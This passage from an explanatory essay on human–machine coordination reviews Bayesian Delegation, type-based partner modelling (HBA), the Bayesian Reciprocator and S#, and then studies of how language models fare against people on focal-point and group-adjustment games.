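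Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler cooks. One starts with equal probabilities for all allocations, and another never updates its prior. A third, "divide and conquer", does not consider sharing a sub-task. The fourth, "greedy", ignores its partners and does whatever it can finish soonest. The table gives the average number of steps, up to a limit of 100, that pairs needed across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe.

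| Cook | With its own kind | With divide and conquer | With greedy | Average with the other four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35 | 59 | 59 | 48 |
| Equal starting probabilities | 50 | 60 | 61 | 49 |
| No updating | 38 | 60 | 63 | 50 |
| Divide and conquer | 72 | 72 | 71 | 62 |
| Greedy | 71 | 71 | 71 | 63 |

Bayesian Delegation did best, but with unfamiliar partners its lead over the two closest rivals was small. The cook with equal starting probabilities needed about half a step more, which is within the margin of error, and the cook that never learned about its partner needed fewer than two extra steps. The last two cooks, which cannot plan to share a sub-task, were at least 12 steps behind. With strangers, then, being able to represent shared work mattered more than inferring who was doing what.

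These strangers were all other programs. The only human participants were 45 observers, who watched six short scenes of two cooks and judged how likely each cook was to be doing each sub-task. Their average judgements correlated at 0.78 with the probabilities from Bayesian Delegation, compared with 0.69 for each of the two next-best models and 0.17 for the greedy model. This is encouraging because the method had no human data to learn from. But the observers watched the kitchen from above, with nothing else to do, and people might make worse or different inferences while cooking. The result also does not show that people would act on their inferences as Bayesian Delegation does.

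### When the partner is not on the list

All three methods assume that the designer has thought of the right hypotheses. The cognitive strategy has only one, that people match common p-belief. HBA uses a list of types, and Bayesian Delegation uses a list of sub-tasks and assumes that cooks pursue them fairly efficiently. Bayes' rule only distributes probability among the hypotheses the designer included, so the least wrong one can get a very high probability even if none of them is right.

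The bold and cautious types show how much a player can lose this way. With even odds on the two types and a threshold of 0.7, a player starts by playing safe. Suppose the partner is neither type, but starts with the safe action and then copies the player's last move. Each safe choice by the partner makes the player more pessimistic, so both keep playing safe until the game ends. One risky choice would have shown that the partner was willing to follow, but a player who is sure the partner is one of the two types has no reason to try it.

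The weighted sum helps when a partner changes from one listed type to another. For partners who match no type, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy added "conceptual types." A conceptual type specifies which situations a partner is likely to treat as similar, and its predictions for each kind of situation come from observing what the partner does. The method depends on how similarity is measured, and in a simulated food-gathering task, only one of the four measures they tried gave good results.

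In a harder version of the task, with three players and several partner types missing from the list, HBA with ordinary Bayesian updating was more than twice as efficient as three learning algorithms that had no list, and with the weighted sum it was more than three times as efficient. Adding conceptual types made no significant difference, because the unlisted partners behaved much like listed ones. A short list can therefore be enough if it covers roughly the right range of behaviour. However, six people who played the same role did better than a version of HBA that was given its partners' true types.

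Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, describe an agent that infers a partner's motives rather than behaviours. The agent, called the Bayesian Reciprocator, estimates how likely a partner is to be selfish, altruistic or a reciprocator like itself. A motive implies a choice in any game, so the agent can use what it learns in one game to predict the partner in another. It values a partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner is a reciprocator. For example, it will give up 1 unit of payoff to give a partner 3 as long as that belief, which starts at one half, is above one third.

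The agent also needs to know what its partner believes about it, because a reciprocator may have a good reason to withhold help. Like the cooks, it avoids nested beliefs by using only what both players have observed. In simulated populations it did better than well-known simple strategies and extended cooperation to more settings. But its prior covered all the kinds of player in those populations, so the simulations did not test it with a kind of partner it had no hypothesis for.

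Another remedy is to do without a model of the partner. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) describes S#, a program with a set of ready-made strategies and a running estimate of how much it can expect to earn. It chooses among the strategies it expects to earn at least that much, preferring those that fit the partner's latest proposal. It also sends simple messages about its plans. In three studies with 220 people, S# cooperated with people about as well as they cooperated with each other. In the third study, being able to exchange messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. A machine that can announce its plans has less need to guess what its partner expects, but many coordination problems don't allow messages.

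### Language models and the obvious choice

Most of these programs predate the spread of large language models. Such models need no list of types because they learn from huge amounts of human writing, which may help them predict what people will find obvious. This ability would be useful in games where every matching pair of choices has the same payoff. People often solve such games by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out for some reason unrelated to the payoffs.

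Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and 50 in Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. Each question has a short list of options, such as five times of the week, and players succeed if they pick the same one. The researchers multiplied the chance that two randomly chosen players match by the number of options, so random choice scores 1. The Amsterdam group scored 1.85 and the Nottingham group scored 2.18.

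A mixed group of models matched the people in Amsterdam but did clearly worse than those in Nottingham. On the question about times, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime in the list.

More reasoning did not help. At its highest reasoning setting, one model often chose 1978, the year Nottingham's football team won the league. With longer reasoning, the model also often picked the first option on the list. This fits poorly with level-k models, in which thinking longer about the partner systematically changes the answer.

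Telling the models that they and their partner were both people from Nottingham did help, raising their score on the question about times to 4.74 out of 5. The ordinary instructions described the partner as another language model, so the models' original answers do not necessarily show that they misjudged people.

Most of these scores measure how well models agree with each other. To see how well models would match people, Aharon and colleagues pooled human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Under the ordinary instructions, the pooled score was below the human score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. About half of the pairs in a pooled sample contain one person and one model, so if the model agrees with itself as often as people agree with each other, the shortfall for mixed pairs is twice as large. Mixed pairs would then score about 0.8 in Amsterdam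 and 0.4 in Nottingham, which is worse than choosing at random. When the instructions mentioned the city, the pooled shortfalls fell to 0.09 and 0.49.

The same model did better in a game with a clear spatial cue. Two players each assign the discs on a board to one player or the other, and both lose points for each disc they assign differently. When GPT-oss-120B was paired with recorded human choices, the pair earned about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for two people. A program that assigned each disc to the nearest player earned at least 65, and a simple rule was also hard to beat in the simulated market.

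*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 301 people with 16 models on open questions such as "name any city in the world". People were matched with people and models with models.

| Goal | Pairs of people giving the same answer | Pairs of identical models giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Just give a valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Give the same answer as the partner | 31% | 72% |
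| Give a different answer from the partner | 4% | 27% |

Much of the models' success at matching comes from giving similar answers even when they don't have to match. But they also respond to the goal, choosing the number 1 about 6% of the time when any number would do and 79% of the time when they had to match. Telling a model that its partner was "another person" changed what it wrote about the partner but had little effect on how often its answers matched. If that holds for the Nottingham questions too, naming the city may have helped more than saying that the partner was human.

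Language models also adjust to a group differently from people. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, used a game in which each player submits a number and the group tries to make the total equal a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns how far off the total was. If every player corrects the whole error, the group overshoots. On average, human groups corrected 77% of the error, while groups of language models corrected 139%, overshooting the target.

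In large human groups, 19% of players kept the same number for a whole game, which made it easier for the others to adjust. None of the models did this. The experiment used models that were already old when it was published, so newer ones may do better.

These experiments compare people with models or pair models with recorded answers. Few tests so far have had people and current models coordinate live. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) uses language models as stand-ins for people in a stag hunt on a grid. Ballestero and colleagues' agreement rates suggest that such stand-ins would be much more similar to one another than the people they replace are.

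Recorded answers are also limited because people may choose differently when they know their partner is a machine. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had the same people play a beauty contest for money against other people and against language models. In this game, the player whose number is closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. People chose significantly lower numbers against the models, and more of them chose zero. Those who chose zero mentioned the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their willingness to cooperate.

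This is not a coordination game, but people might also choose differently in one when their partner is a computer. After a private message, a baker may trust a computer more than a human butcher if she believes that it will reason perfectly. She may trust it less after a loudspeaker announcement if she doubts that it understands what the loudspeaker means to people. A machine that predicts her choice from games between people would not account for either change.
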